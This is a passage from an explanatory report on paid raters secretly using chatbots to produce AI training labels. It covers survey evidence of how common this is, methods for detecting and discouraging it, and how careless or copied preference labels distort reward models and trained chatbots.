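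Most of the 44 researchers inferred AI use from the answers. Twenty-eight cited a writing style that looked like AI, and 28 cited suspiciously quick work. Nine said workers had told them voluntarily. The survey may also have attracted researchers who already saw this as a problem. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

A researcher's discard rate doesn't measure AI use either. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked Prolific workers in 14 languages to write the moral of a story without using AI. They discarded about 12% of the morals for being too similar to ones language models had written. One of these was "Prejudices and jealousy destroy human lives", which resembled GPT-4o's version. A person could easily have written that unaided, since there are only so many ways to sum up a story about jealousy in a sentence.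 The filter would also miss anyone whose chatbot produced a more unusual moral.

### OpenAI's contractors

Cox provides the most direct evidence that people who train chatbots use AI to do the work, but doesn't report what share of them do. His September 2026 report draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects. One document, written for the reviewers who check other contractors' work, bans AI outright, including the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation for reviewers' comments.

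The reviewers are supposed to catch contractors who use AI, but they must not use AI detectors such as GPTZero, which the document describes as unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive words, frequent em dashes and work that comes back very quickly, and judge the overall pattern rather than any one clue. They must not tell the contractor what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. In the contractors' Slack channels, people post examples and ask whether they are looking at AI, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes.

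Two of the three said people had lost the work for using AI. One contractor saw colleagues using AI "all the time" and called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted to using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they "just needed a little boost" and that the work had brought them no joy.

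Two of the contractors worked for the vendor Mercor. A spokesperson told Cox that Mercor's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that the company invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. Neither the spokesperson's statement nor the leaked documents included the number of people removed.

The contractor estimated that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". That could be a small share. On a project with 10,000 people, a hundred dismissals would seem like a lot to anyone following the Slack channel, but would be only 1%. Far more people could be using AI than are caught, and some of those caught may have written their own work in a style that reviewers distrust.

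Reviewers mostly detect AI use through clues in contractors' writing, such as em dashes and repeated words in critiques and explanations. The machine-written reasoning in Scale's Bulba project also appeared in this kind of text. A contractor who lets a chatbot choose between two responses and submits only the choice leaves no such clues. The dismissals therefore confirm that people on these projects use AI, but don't show how many preference labels are copied from a chatbot.

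### From writing to rating

Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro predicted in their journal article that workers would soon use language models for multiple-choice questions too, if they weren't already. The chat histories show that they do. Sehgal and colleagues sorted the assisted submissions by the kind of answer ChatGPT had supplied. In 52.6% of them, it had helped with at least one bounded answer (a choice, a rating, a number or an exact word). In 57.5%, it had helped with free text, and some submissions included both. In 55.1%, it had helped with an attitude, a preference, an evaluation or some other personal answer.

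This is the closest anyone has come to measuring copied ratings directly. It works out at about 3,700 submissions with help on a bounded answer, or 0.5% of the total. The researchers don't report how many studies asked for ratings, but most surveys contain some multiple-choice questions, so the rate among studies with such questions is probably not much higher. Fewer studies probably ask for written answers, which would mean that people turned to ChatGPT considerably more often when they had something to write.

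A submission can also contain many labels, since one survey might ask for forty ratings. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker exchanged only one message and reply with ChatGPT. The share of individual ratings that people copied could therefore be well below 0.5%.

There is another hint that people use chatbots for written answers but not for multiple-choice questions. Xu and Malkin used a multiple-choice question to test whether participants had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the participants flagged for using AI did, compared with 91% of the others. The researchers suspect that the flagged participants used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without paying attention.

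That would make sense, given how much effort each option saves. The table gives rough times for four tasks. These are guesses, except for the four minutes for a summary, which the MTurk researchers estimated.

| Task | Doing it properly | Using a chatbot | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an abstract in 100 words | 4 minutes | 1 minute | Not an option |
| Choose between two short replies | 1 minute | 1 minute | A few seconds |
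| Choose between two 500-word responses | 5 minutes | 1 minute | A few seconds |
| Choose between them, check the facts and write reasons | 15 minutes | 2 minutes | Not an option |

A chatbot saves almost no time on the two replies to the panicking presenter, because pasting them in takes about as long as reading them. With longer responses it saves several minutes, but a rater who doesn't care about the answer can save even more by guessing. A chatbot is most useful when the rater has to explain the choice, because guessing doesn't produce an explanation. Project Lily's contractors have to write critiques, so the studies of writing tasks are more relevant to them than to raters who only click.

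Accuracy checks can also make using a chatbot more attractive than guessing. A rater who picks at random will soon fail gold questions, but a chatbot should get most of these easy pairs right. Stricter checks might therefore leave a vendor with fewer careless labels but more labels copied from a chatbot. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows from the same incentives that lead people to skim.

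Saving time may not be the main reason people use chatbots. In the drone survey, participants flagged for AI use took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else, although a difference that size could be chance. Some people may use a chatbot because it makes the work less tiring, even if it isn't faster. Hourly pay wouldn't change that, because a contractor on $50 an hour who wants "a little boost" gets the same pay for less effort.

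Vendors' projects also differ from Prolific studies in ways that could make chatbot use more or less common. A rater who does the same kind of comparison hundreds of times has more reason to set up an easy way to pass it to a chatbot than someone taking a different ten-minute survey each time. The tasks are also often longer and better paid, and Sehgal and colleagues saw more assistance under those conditions. But a rater can lose a well-paid job for using a chatbot, while the Prolific workers nearly always got paid.

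A developer who buys 500,000 labels could therefore receive anywhere from 5,000 copied labels, at a rate of 1%, to about 167,000, at a rate of one-third. Looking closely at a few raters wouldn't narrow that range. If copying were as concentrated as on Prolific, one rater in twenty would supply nearly two-thirds of the copied labels, and a check of ten raters picked at random would miss all of these heavy users about 60% of the time.

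## Can machine-made ratings be detected or prevented?

A vendor might suspect that a rater used a chatbot after reading a single written explanation in a chatbot's style. But a choice of "A" with no explanation looks the same whether a person or a chatbot made it, so the vendor can only find choices copied from a chatbot by comparing many labels.

### Checking written explanations

Veselovsky and colleagues trained a classifier to detect machine-written summaries in their Prolific studies. In tests, more than 99% of the summaries it marked as machine-written were in fact machine-written, and it detected more than 96% of all machine-written summaries. When the researchers ran their workers' summaries through GPTZero, a commercial detector, the two tools gave different results for about one summary in seven. Their overall estimates of AI use in the first Prolific study were still similar, at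 33.3% and 28.5%, so detectors can produce similar totals while flagging different workers.

Classifiers are also less accurate when someone has paraphrased the text or when a person and a model wrote it together, according to research that Velutharambath and colleagues reviewed. A rater who writes down real reasons and asks a chatbot to tidy them up produces this kind of mixed text. Explanations of ratings are also often only a sentence or two long, which gives a classifier little text to analyze.

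Human readers make mistakes too. Two researchers read every answer in the drone survey by Xu and Malkin. They missed 11 participants flagged by the paste records or by their own admission, and they suspected six others. Most of those they seem to have wrongly suspected were on Prolific, where few participants used AI. The readers rated the flagged answers as more polished and more detailed, so a rater who writes a careful explanation may look more suspicious.

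Keystroke and paste records show whether text was typed or pasted into the form. In the drone survey, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted something at least once, so a single paste is weak evidence of chatbot use. The pasted text can be stronger evidence. One participant pasted an answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's website, and deleted those words before submitting. Paste records miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer, and they can implicate people who draft their answers in another program.

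How often someone leaves the page is weaker evidence. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who switched tabs at least as many times as there were questions requiring written answers. This matched their main method for 79.9% of participants, but flagging no one would have matched it for 77%, because the main method flagged only 46 of the 199. Raters who check facts also have to leave the page, and may paste in a name or a figure from a source. For this reason, Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* warns researchers against using the company's own AI check on tasks that require outside research.

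Completion time catches only extreme cases. Veselovsky and colleagues counted a summary as impossibly fast if the worker would have had to read more than 400 words a minute and type more than 80. For a 400-word abstract and a 100-word summary, the cutoff is two minutes and 15 seconds. People who admitted using AI finished 21.9% sooner than the rest but were still slow enough to pass for ordinary workers. The flagged participants in the drone survey weren't faster than the others. An impossibly short time on a comparison could also mean that the rater guessed rather than used a chatbot.

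Xu and Malkin got better results with a harmless question: "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Sixteen of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153. The others more often named a relative, a friend or a performer. When asked the shape of a red ball, 41% of the flagged participants wrote more than one word, compared with 6% of the others. A vendor could add questions like these to a rating project but would have to keep changing them, and some raters who write their own answers would also name Turing.

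### Honest workers who get flagged

Prolific has an automated check for AI-written answers, which looks at more than 15 kinds of behavior, such as pasting and switching tabs. Prolific reports that in its tests, 98.7% of the answers the check flagged were AI-assisted, and that it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the genuine answers. Both figures can be right only if at least about 30% of the test answers were AI-assisted. When AI use is rarer, a larger share of the flags are mistakes.

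Suppose the check examines 10,000 submissions and catches every case of AI use. It also wrongly flags about 0.6% of honest submissions. If a third of the submissions are AI-assisted, it flags those 3,333 and 40 honest ones, so about 1% of the flagged submissions are honest. If only 1% are AI-assisted, as in the chat histories from Prolific, it flags those 100 and 59 honest ones, so more than a third of the flagged submissions are honest.

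A study that Prolific funded shows how false alarms can affect a result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the researchers ran Prolific's checker on about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text that a person probably hadn't written. If the checker wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine responses, it would flag about 29 of the 4,800 even if nobody had used AI, and 1% is only 48. The checker also flagged around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company, far too many to be false alarms.

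A small error rate also adds up for someone who does this work regularly. If every study had used the check, an honest worker with 1,750 submissions, the average among those who shared their chat histories, could expect about ten false flags. Some workers would probably get more of them than others, because someone who always drafts answers in another program would look suspicious every time.

Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had observed workers using language models, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers from their studies, and seven withheld payment. Only five had used an automated detector, so many of these decisions must have rested on writing style or speed.

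### When the rater submits only a choice

None of this helps much if the rater submits only a choice. In *What are authenticity checks?*, Prolific tells researchers not to use its AI-writing check in studies without written answers. The choice itself may not reveal that a machine made it, either. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) compared a language model's ratings with people's. It found the model statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, but not on PolitiFact, a collection of fact-checked political claims.

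Checking whether raters agree with each other won't catch labels copied from a chatbot, because a chatbot often picks the response that most people prefer. Raters who copy the same chatbot will also agree with each other, which raises all their agreement scores.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted peer prediction to this problem. Their method rewards raters for agreeing with each other in ways that a language model's labels can't explain. It works as follows:

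1. The buyer has a language model label the comparisons, or a sample of them.
2. The buyer groups the comparisons by the model's label, so that all those where the model prefers A are together.
3. For each comparison, the buyer picks another rater who judged it and adds a point if the two agree.
4. The buyer then looks at that other rater's answer to a different comparison in the same group, and subtracts a point if it matches the first rater's original answer.
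5. The buyer averages the points within each group and combines the groups according to their size.

The result for each group is

$$\text{score} = \Pr(\text{agree on the same comparison}) - \Pr(\text{agree on different comparisons})$$

Suppose that when the model prefers A, careful raters choose A 70% of the time, and two of them agree on the same comparison 70% of the time. If they judge two different ones of these comparisons, they match only by chance, with both choosing A or both choosing B 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The table shows how three raters would do when the method compares them with careful raters.

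| Rater | Agreement on the same comparison | Agreement on different comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | 70% | 58% | 0.12 |
| Copies the model's A every time | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A plain agreement check would give the careful rater and the copier the same 70%. The new method separates them because careful raters tend to disagree with the model on the same comparisons. For example, the model may rate a long, confident response A above B, even though most people find A condescending. If one careful rater chooses B, another is likely to choose it too. Someone who always answers A misses these cases. A rater who copies half the labels and judges the rest carefully would score 0.06.

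The grouping is essential because without it, copiers can score as well as careful raters. Suppose the model prefers A in half of all comparisons and B in the other half, and careful raters side with it 70% of the time in both halves. If the comparisons were not grouped, careful raters and copiers would each agree with their peers 70% of the time on the same comparison and 50% of the time on different ones, so both would score 0.20.

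Many projects use a scale instead of a simple choice. The method then treats two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same comparison more often than expected by chance. For example, "A is slightly better" and "A is much better" might count as agreement.

### Tests with simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of real labels. One contained 3,459 social media comments that MTurk workers had judged for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The other had 10,461 comparisons of chatbot responses, which Prolific workers had rated on a five-point scale. Four people, two of them experts, had judged each comparison.

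Nobody knew which of the original raters had cheated, if any, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of the raters became copiers, who submitted a language model's label every time. Others answered at random or mostly gave the majority's answer. The copiers used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or a small model (Mistral, Gemma or Phi).

The next table gives the results for comparisons of chatbot responses. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen real rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Error-rate estimation is an older method that estimates the correct answers and each rater's reliability together. In the last column, the buyer used the same model as the copiers.

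| Model the copiers used | Plain agreement | Agreement minus chance | Error-rate estimation | Grouping by the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The new grouping method was far better than the others against copiers who used GPT-4, the strongest model in the test. With the four weaker models, error-rate estimation did as well as grouping or better. Grouping's main advantage is that it rarely fails badly. In the worst tenth of the GPT-4 trials, it scored 0.77 or less, while the other methods in the table scored 0.43 or less, which means they rated cheaters above real workers.

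Even 0.85 is not enough to justify firing people. If the scores of honest and dishonest raters follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 5% of honest raters would catch about 43% of dishonest ones. Among 1,000 raters, 50 of them dishonest, it would flag about 21 dishonest raters and 48 honest ones. A vendor could reasonably use the score to decide whose work to check more closely, or to estimate the quality of a whole batch of labels.

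### What the method assumes

The method assumes that, after the buyer allows for the model's labels, careful raters' labels are more closely related to each other than copiers' labels are to anyone's. Zhang and colleagues found that this held when the buyer and the copiers used the same model, except with GPT-4 on the comparisons of chatbot responses. A model can give different answers when asked twice, so the buyer's labels don't fully explain the copiers'. On the researchers' measure of the remaining connection, two sets of GPT-4 labels scored 0.256 and two human raters scored 0.225. Copiers could therefore outscore careful raters if there were so many that they were mostly compared with each other. At most a fifth of the raters in the simulations were copiers, which may be why the method still worked.

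If the buyer's labels come from a different model than the one the copiers used, they explain less of the copiers' ratings. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several models and keeping each rater's lowest result. This worked when the copiers used two models and the buyer had labels from both. But all five models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's raters have much better ones. As models improve, their choices may become harder to distinguish from careful human judgment. The researchers warn that the method could reward the wrong people if models come to judge much better than humans.

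The mathematical guarantee for ordinary cheating also covers only raters who judge some comparisons themselves and copy or guess on the rest. It doesn't cover a rater who reads both responses, forms an opinion and then changes it after consulting a chatbot. A stronger guarantee would cover such mixtures of human and chatbot judgment, but it requires the buyer's labels to explain nearly everything the copiers' labels have in common, and the tests showed that they don't.

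A more basic problem is that the researchers assume each question has an underlying answer, which careful raters see more or less clearly, and preferences may not have one. Suppose every comparison in the group is a matter of taste, and 70% of people prefer A each time. Two careful raters would then agree 58% of the time, whether they judged the same comparison or different ones, so they would score zero. The method would treat them as if they had copied their answers.

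A rater with unusual tastes can score below zero, because someone who consistently prefers the less popular reply may agree with others less on the same comparison than on different ones. An honest rater who shares the chatbot's taste scores zero, like a copier. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used another form of peer prediction to score language models. They say that the usual assumption that all participants start from the same beliefs is unrealistic and is the biggest barrier to using such methods in practice. They prove that a large and varied group can largely make up for differences in belief, but their proof concerns a different scoring rule.

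The method also needs at least two people to judge the same comparison, and developers usually buy only one label per comparison. In the 70% example, a vendor would need about 90 shared comparisons per rater to set a pass mark that 80% of careful raters but only 5% of copiers would reach. The model's labels are cheaper. Having a model label half the comparisons was usually enough to beat the version without groups, and labeling 20% was sometimes enough.

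Zhang and colleagues also tried extending the idea to written work, using reviews of 500 research papers. They had GPT-4 reduce each review to 19 judgments, such as whether it praised or criticised the experiments, and then removed what the reviews had in common with a machine-written one. This separated human reviewers from simulated copiers better than comparing the reviews directly. The same method could be used to check whether the opinions in raters' critiques came from a chatbot, regardless of who wrote the sentences. The researchers describe the test as preliminary, and noise in the human reviews left much to improve.

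### Asking people not to, and making it harder

In July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues tested whether they could discourage workers from using AI, instead of detecting it afterwards. They paid 720 Prolific workers £10 an hour to summarise medical abstracts, and randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of the task. They asked some workers to write "in your own words", and told others that they must not use ChatGPT or similar tools and that the researchers would be monitoring them. They also made copying harder for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copying and pasting. The table gives the share of summaries written with a language model in each version, as estimated by the researchers' classifier.

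| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut AI use by a little over 40%. On average across the table, the image lowered it by about eight percentage points, disabling pasting lowered it by about seven, and the direct request lowered it by about six. The polite request to use one's own words lowered it by two points, which could be chance. Each cell had about 80 workers, so the individual figures are rough. The 95% interval for the lowest figure runs from 11.8% to 20.4%.

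Telling workers not to use AI seems to have discouraged them from admitting it more than from doing it. Where nothing obstructed AI use, 15.8% of workers who got no request admitted using it, compared with 3.0% of those told not to. The classifier's estimate of use fell much less, from 27.6% to 24.0%. The researchers also applied a strict test based on impossibly quick work and traces of ChatGPT's formatting. Of the 31 workers identified this way, only 11 admitted using AI.

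Prolific cites this experiment on its advice page as evidence that clear instructions reduce AI use "from 10.9% to 7.1%". Those figures come from the strict test, which misses most cases. Their 95% intervals overlap heavily (4.9–18.3% and 3.0–12.1%), so the experiment can't show that the direct request alone had this effect.

Discouraging AI use can make the work worse. Veselovsky and colleagues measured quality by the share of important words from the abstract that appeared in the summary. Machine-written summaries kept 40% of them and human-written ones 31%. In the journal version, they report that directly asking workers not to use AI lowered this share by 5.8%. They suggest that workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract in case it looked like cheating. Summaries that copy the original wording score higher on this measure, so some of the loss may not matter to a reader.

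The drone survey gave less clear results. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin told 50 participants why they needed real people's opinions and asked them to agree not to use AI. They flagged none of these participants for AI use, compared with four of 50 who didn't get the request, but a difference that small could be due to chance. On MTurk, they disabled copying and pasting for 51 participants. At least 27.5% still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Keystroke records were missing for about one in seven, which suggests that those participants had interfered with the survey's code.

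The researchers had relied mainly on pasting to detect AI use, so disabling it removed their main evidence. The lower rate under the restriction, compared with 83.7% on MTurk without it, may therefore overstate how well the restriction worked. Veselovsky and colleagues faced the same problem. A vendor that disables pasting may receive fewer copied answers but also catch a smaller share of those that remain.

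It's unclear how much of this applies to comparisons. Disabling pasting in the answer box doesn't affect a rater who only has to click. Stopping raters from copying the responses would make it less convenient to consult a chatbot. Showing the responses as images might once have done the same, but ChatGPT has become able to read images since Veselovsky and colleagues ran their experiment, so a rater can now give it a screenshot. Images would also make it harder for an honest rater to search for a name or a quotation. Asking raters not to use AI is easy, but OpenAI's contractors already work under a ban, and some use it anyway.

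### Paying raters to catch a model's mistakes

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proposes changing what raters are paid for. In the paper's model, a buyer pays workers for correct answers and gives them an AI suggestion for each task, which they can check or simply accept. As the AI gets better, checking changes the answer less often, so workers have less reason to do it.

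Suppose checking the AI's answer takes time worth 50 cents to the worker and always catches a mistake. If the AI is wrong on 10% of tasks, the bonus for a correct answer has to be at least $5 to make checking worthwhile, because only one check in ten turns a wrong answer into a right one. If the AI is wrong on 1% of tasks, the bonus has to be at least $50. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment based only on accuracy, the cost of keeping workers attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The result also covers ordinary gold questions and agreement checks.

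Yin and colleagues propose planting tasks on which the AI's suggestion is wrong and paying a bonus only for correcting those. If 5% of the tasks are planted, a $10 bonus makes checking worthwhile for workers. It costs the buyer an average of 50 cents per task, however accurate the AI is on everything else. The planted mistakes have to look natural, or workers will check only the suggestions that look suspicious. To create them, the researchers suggest altering the AI's suggestions or reusing mistakes that people caught earlier.

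A rater who secretly consults a chatbot is in a similar position, except that the vendor doesn't control the chatbot. The vendor would have to collect comparisons that popular models get wrong, and replace them as the models improved. This could work for a response with a subtle factual error, where the right answer is known, but not for the two replies to the panicking presenter, because nobody can say that a chatbot chose the wrong one. The proposal also assumes that workers calculate what checking is worth to them. Someone who uses a chatbot because the work is dull may not respond to a bonus they receive on one task in twenty.

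### What platforms do now

Prolific's current guide, *What to do with flagged responses?*, says a researcher who only suspects AI use should pay the worker and exclude the response from the analysis. Rejecting the response denies the worker payment and goes on their record, and too many rejections end their access to studies. The guide calls false positives "a real harm", but allows rejection when the automated check gives a high-confidence result, after a brief review by the researcher. For less certain results, it recommends looking at the individual answers and asking the worker for an explanation.

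A flagged worker gets a warning, and repeated flags can lead to a temporary ban from studies. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, which explains the rules to workers, says support staff can't shorten a ban. Workers can dispute a rejection with the researcher and then with Prolific. This gives them more protection than OpenAI's contractors appear to have, since reviewers there must not reveal what made them suspicious.

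Prolific has a separate check for software that completes a study by itself, because such software can pass standard survey checks. It looks for unnatural behavior on every type of question, including multiple choice. Both checks are on by default in AI Task Builder, Prolific's tool for AI data projects. But if a project collects only choices, the AI-writing check has no writing to examine. The automation check isn't designed to catch a person who asks a chatbot for its opinion and then clicks the answer by hand.

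More intrusive monitoring might catch some of these people. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort. Privacy law may limit such monitoring in Europe, where Outlier's tracking has led to complaints. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to record only patterns such as typing and pasting, never sensitive information, and to check that any tracking by IP address complies with EU data protection rules.

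Amazon closed MTurk, the platform with the highest measured rates of AI use, on September 30, 2026, after 21 years. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* quotes a notice that attributes the decision to a routine assessment of Amazon's services and doesn't mention AI use by workers. According to the notice from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the closure also removed these workers from two other Amazon services that companies used to label data and review AI output. Buyers who relied on these workers now have to find raters elsewhere, and some of the same people may be working there.

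## What happens to the trained model when labels are careless or copied?

No check catches every bad label, so some careless and copied labels will end up in the training data. Their effect depends on how many there are and whether their errors are in the same direction.

### Shrinking a preference or reversing it

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. If a share *c* of the labels is faulty, and a faulty label favors A with probability *q*, the share of all labels that favor A is

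$$(1-c) \times 0.6 + c\,q$$

If 35% of the labels are coin flips, *q* is 0.5 and A's share is 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.5, or 56.5%. A still scores higher, but the gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores falls from about 0.41 to 0.26. More coin flips move A's share closer to 50% but never below it.

A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 6.5. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, the developer needs (10/6.5)², or about 2.4, times as many labels to be as sure as before that A is ahead.

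Now suppose raters copied the 35% from a chatbot that picks A only 20% of the time, perhaps because B is longer. A gets 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.2, or 46%, and the reward model learns to score B higher. Buying more labels of this kind would only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer. The order reverses once the copied share passes

$$\frac{0.6-0.5}{0.6-0.2} = 25\%$$

If 90% of people preferred A, 57% of the labels would have to be copied from a chatbot that favors B to reverse the result, so copying is most likely to reverse narrow majorities. Copying from a chatbot that favors the majority's choice makes the majority look larger than it is.

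The 35% is an illustration. It is close to the estimates for one writing task, but it is not a measured rate for preference labels. At 1%, the rate in the Prolific chat histories, A would still get 59.6%.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the score gap the reward model has learned. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for the ideal result of this training, in which a score gap of *g* multiplies the odds of A over B by *e*<sup>*g*/*λ*</sup>, where *λ* is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table assumes that the chatbot gave A and B equally often before this training and that *λ* is 0.1, a made-up value.

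| Labels | Share for A | Score gap | How often the trained chatbot picks A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 35% coin flips | 56.5% | 0.26 | 93% |
| 35% copied, chatbot picks A 20% of the time | 46% | −0.16 | 17% |
| 35% copied, chatbot picks A 80% of the time | 67% | 0.71 | 99.9% |

In this example, coin-flip labels hardly affect the final chatbot, but labels copied from a chatbot with different preferences change it from almost certain to choose A to likely to choose B. Real training doesn't reach the ideal, and the numbers depend heavily on *λ*.

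### Why shared mistakes don't average out

If raters make mistakes independently, many of the mistakes cancel when the developer combines their labels. Raters who copy the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose any two labels have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* labels then varies 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as much as it would if they were independent, so they carry only as much information as

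$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent labels. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 labels are worth about 9, and even 10,000 are worth only 10. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who are interested in working conditions that raters share, give the example of 1,000 raters in five groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, they are worth about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is again illustrative, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters.

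A correlation of 0.1 would require about 32% of the labels to be copied, assuming that all copiers get the same answer from the same chatbot and that this answer was equally likely to be A or B. If a fraction *c* of labels is copied, two labels share the chatbot's mistake only if both are copied, which has a probability of *c*², so the correlation *r* is roughly *c*². At 1% copying, *r* is 0.0001, and 100 labels are still as informative as about 99 independent ones.

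This matters when a developer has to choose between a few careful labels and many cheap ones. For example, a developer with $500 to find out whether people prefer warm or blunt replies could buy 100 careful labels at $5 each or 500 cheap ones at $1 each.

| What $500 buys | Equivalent number of careful, independent labels |
|---|---|
| 100 careful labels | 100 |
| 500 cheap labels, 35% of them coin flips | 211 |
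| 500 cheap labels with a correlation of 0.1 | 10 |

At these prices, the cheap labels are a better buy unless more than 55% of them are random guesses. A correlation of 0.008 would eliminate that advantage, and copying less than a tenth of the labels from one chatbot would be enough to produce that correlation. A developer could therefore reasonably accept some carelessness in exchange for more labels, but only if it has reason to believe that the careless raters aren't all taking the same shortcut.

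Each comparison usually gets only one label, so a mistake that raters share appears across many different pairs. If raters copy labels from a chatbot that consistently favors longer responses, the reward model can learn to score longer responses higher in every kind of conversation.

### What happens when researchers corrupt the labels

Several experiments have tested how much damage wrong labels do. Most of them reverse labels, so their figures need converting to apply to labels chosen by coin flip. A coin flip is wrong only half the time, so choosing 35% of the labels this way produces about 17.5% wrong labels.

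Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts and hold conversations. They used a larger model's preferences as the correct labels, then introduced errors into up to 50% of them. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, an extra 10 percentage points of errors lowered the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, the error rate expected if 90% of labels were chosen by coin flip and the rest were correct. Only completely random labels, half of them wrong, made the model worse than its untrained version.

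A more recent experiment imitates careless rating more closely. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) took a public dataset in which people had rated pairs of responses on a seven-step scale, replaced some of the ratings with random steps, and trained a reward model on the altered data. It then tested the model on two benchmarks of response pairs in which one response is known to be better.

| Ratings replaced at random | Correct on RewardBench | Correct on RM-Bench |
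|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| All | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The reward model kept most of its accuracy when half the ratings were random. Its accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 89.7% to 87.8%, probably because the better response is usually obvious. Accuracy on the harder chat questions fell more, from 72.8% to 63.6%. Moving every rating one step up or down made no clear difference, so it doesn't seem to matter much whether a rater clicks "slightly better" or "better". These scores come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

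Neither experiment shows what the errors do to a modern chatbot that people use. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, come a little closer by training Mistral-7B, a small open model, directly on preferred and rejected responses. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of how well a model follows instructions, it scored 17.1 before this training and 32.1 after it. When they reversed a random 20% of the labels, about as many as would be wrong if 40% were chosen by coin flip, the model scored 25.1, which kept a little over half of the improvement.

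#### Errors that are hard to see

A developer may not notice when labels are wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed up to 50% of the labels in a dataset published by Anthropic and trained two reward models on them. The smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 33%. But developers usually check how often the reward model picks the preferred response, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong.

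Wu then generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the damaged reward models to pick the best one, and measured the picks against a reward model trained on undamaged labels. With half the labels reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random picks. The damaged model's own scores still rose as the number of responses to choose from increased, so a developer looking at those scores would have seen steady progress. Its scores also correlated more strongly with response length, at 0.39 compared with 0.16 for undamaged labels. Random labeling errors can therefore lead a reward model to favor longer responses.

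#### Errors that share a direction

Gao and colleagues found that random mistakes and mistakes concentrated on close calls did similar harm. In Wu's experiment, however, reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The results probably differ because Gao and colleagues' simulated raters were still right more often than wrong on close calls, whereas Wu reversed every one of them. Wu's method is closer to what happens when raters copy from a chatbot that consistently disagrees with a narrow majority.

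Cho and colleagues also tested errors that depended on length, by reversing labels so that they favored shorter responses. Dr. DPO, a method designed to cope with wrong labels, did worse than ordinary training on the preference pairs once they had reversed 20% or more of the labels this way. Their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose preference weakens sharply when the model changes slightly, held up better. The model in this test was small and fairly old.

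Nobody appears to have trained one chatbot on labels that paid raters actually copied and another on the same raters' own judgments, then compared the two. The closest substitute is reversing labels by length.

### Where chatbots' choices differ from people's

A label copied from a chatbot does harm only if the chatbot chooses differently than the rater would have. Many studies have examined these differences, because developers often use language models as "judges" to compare responses.

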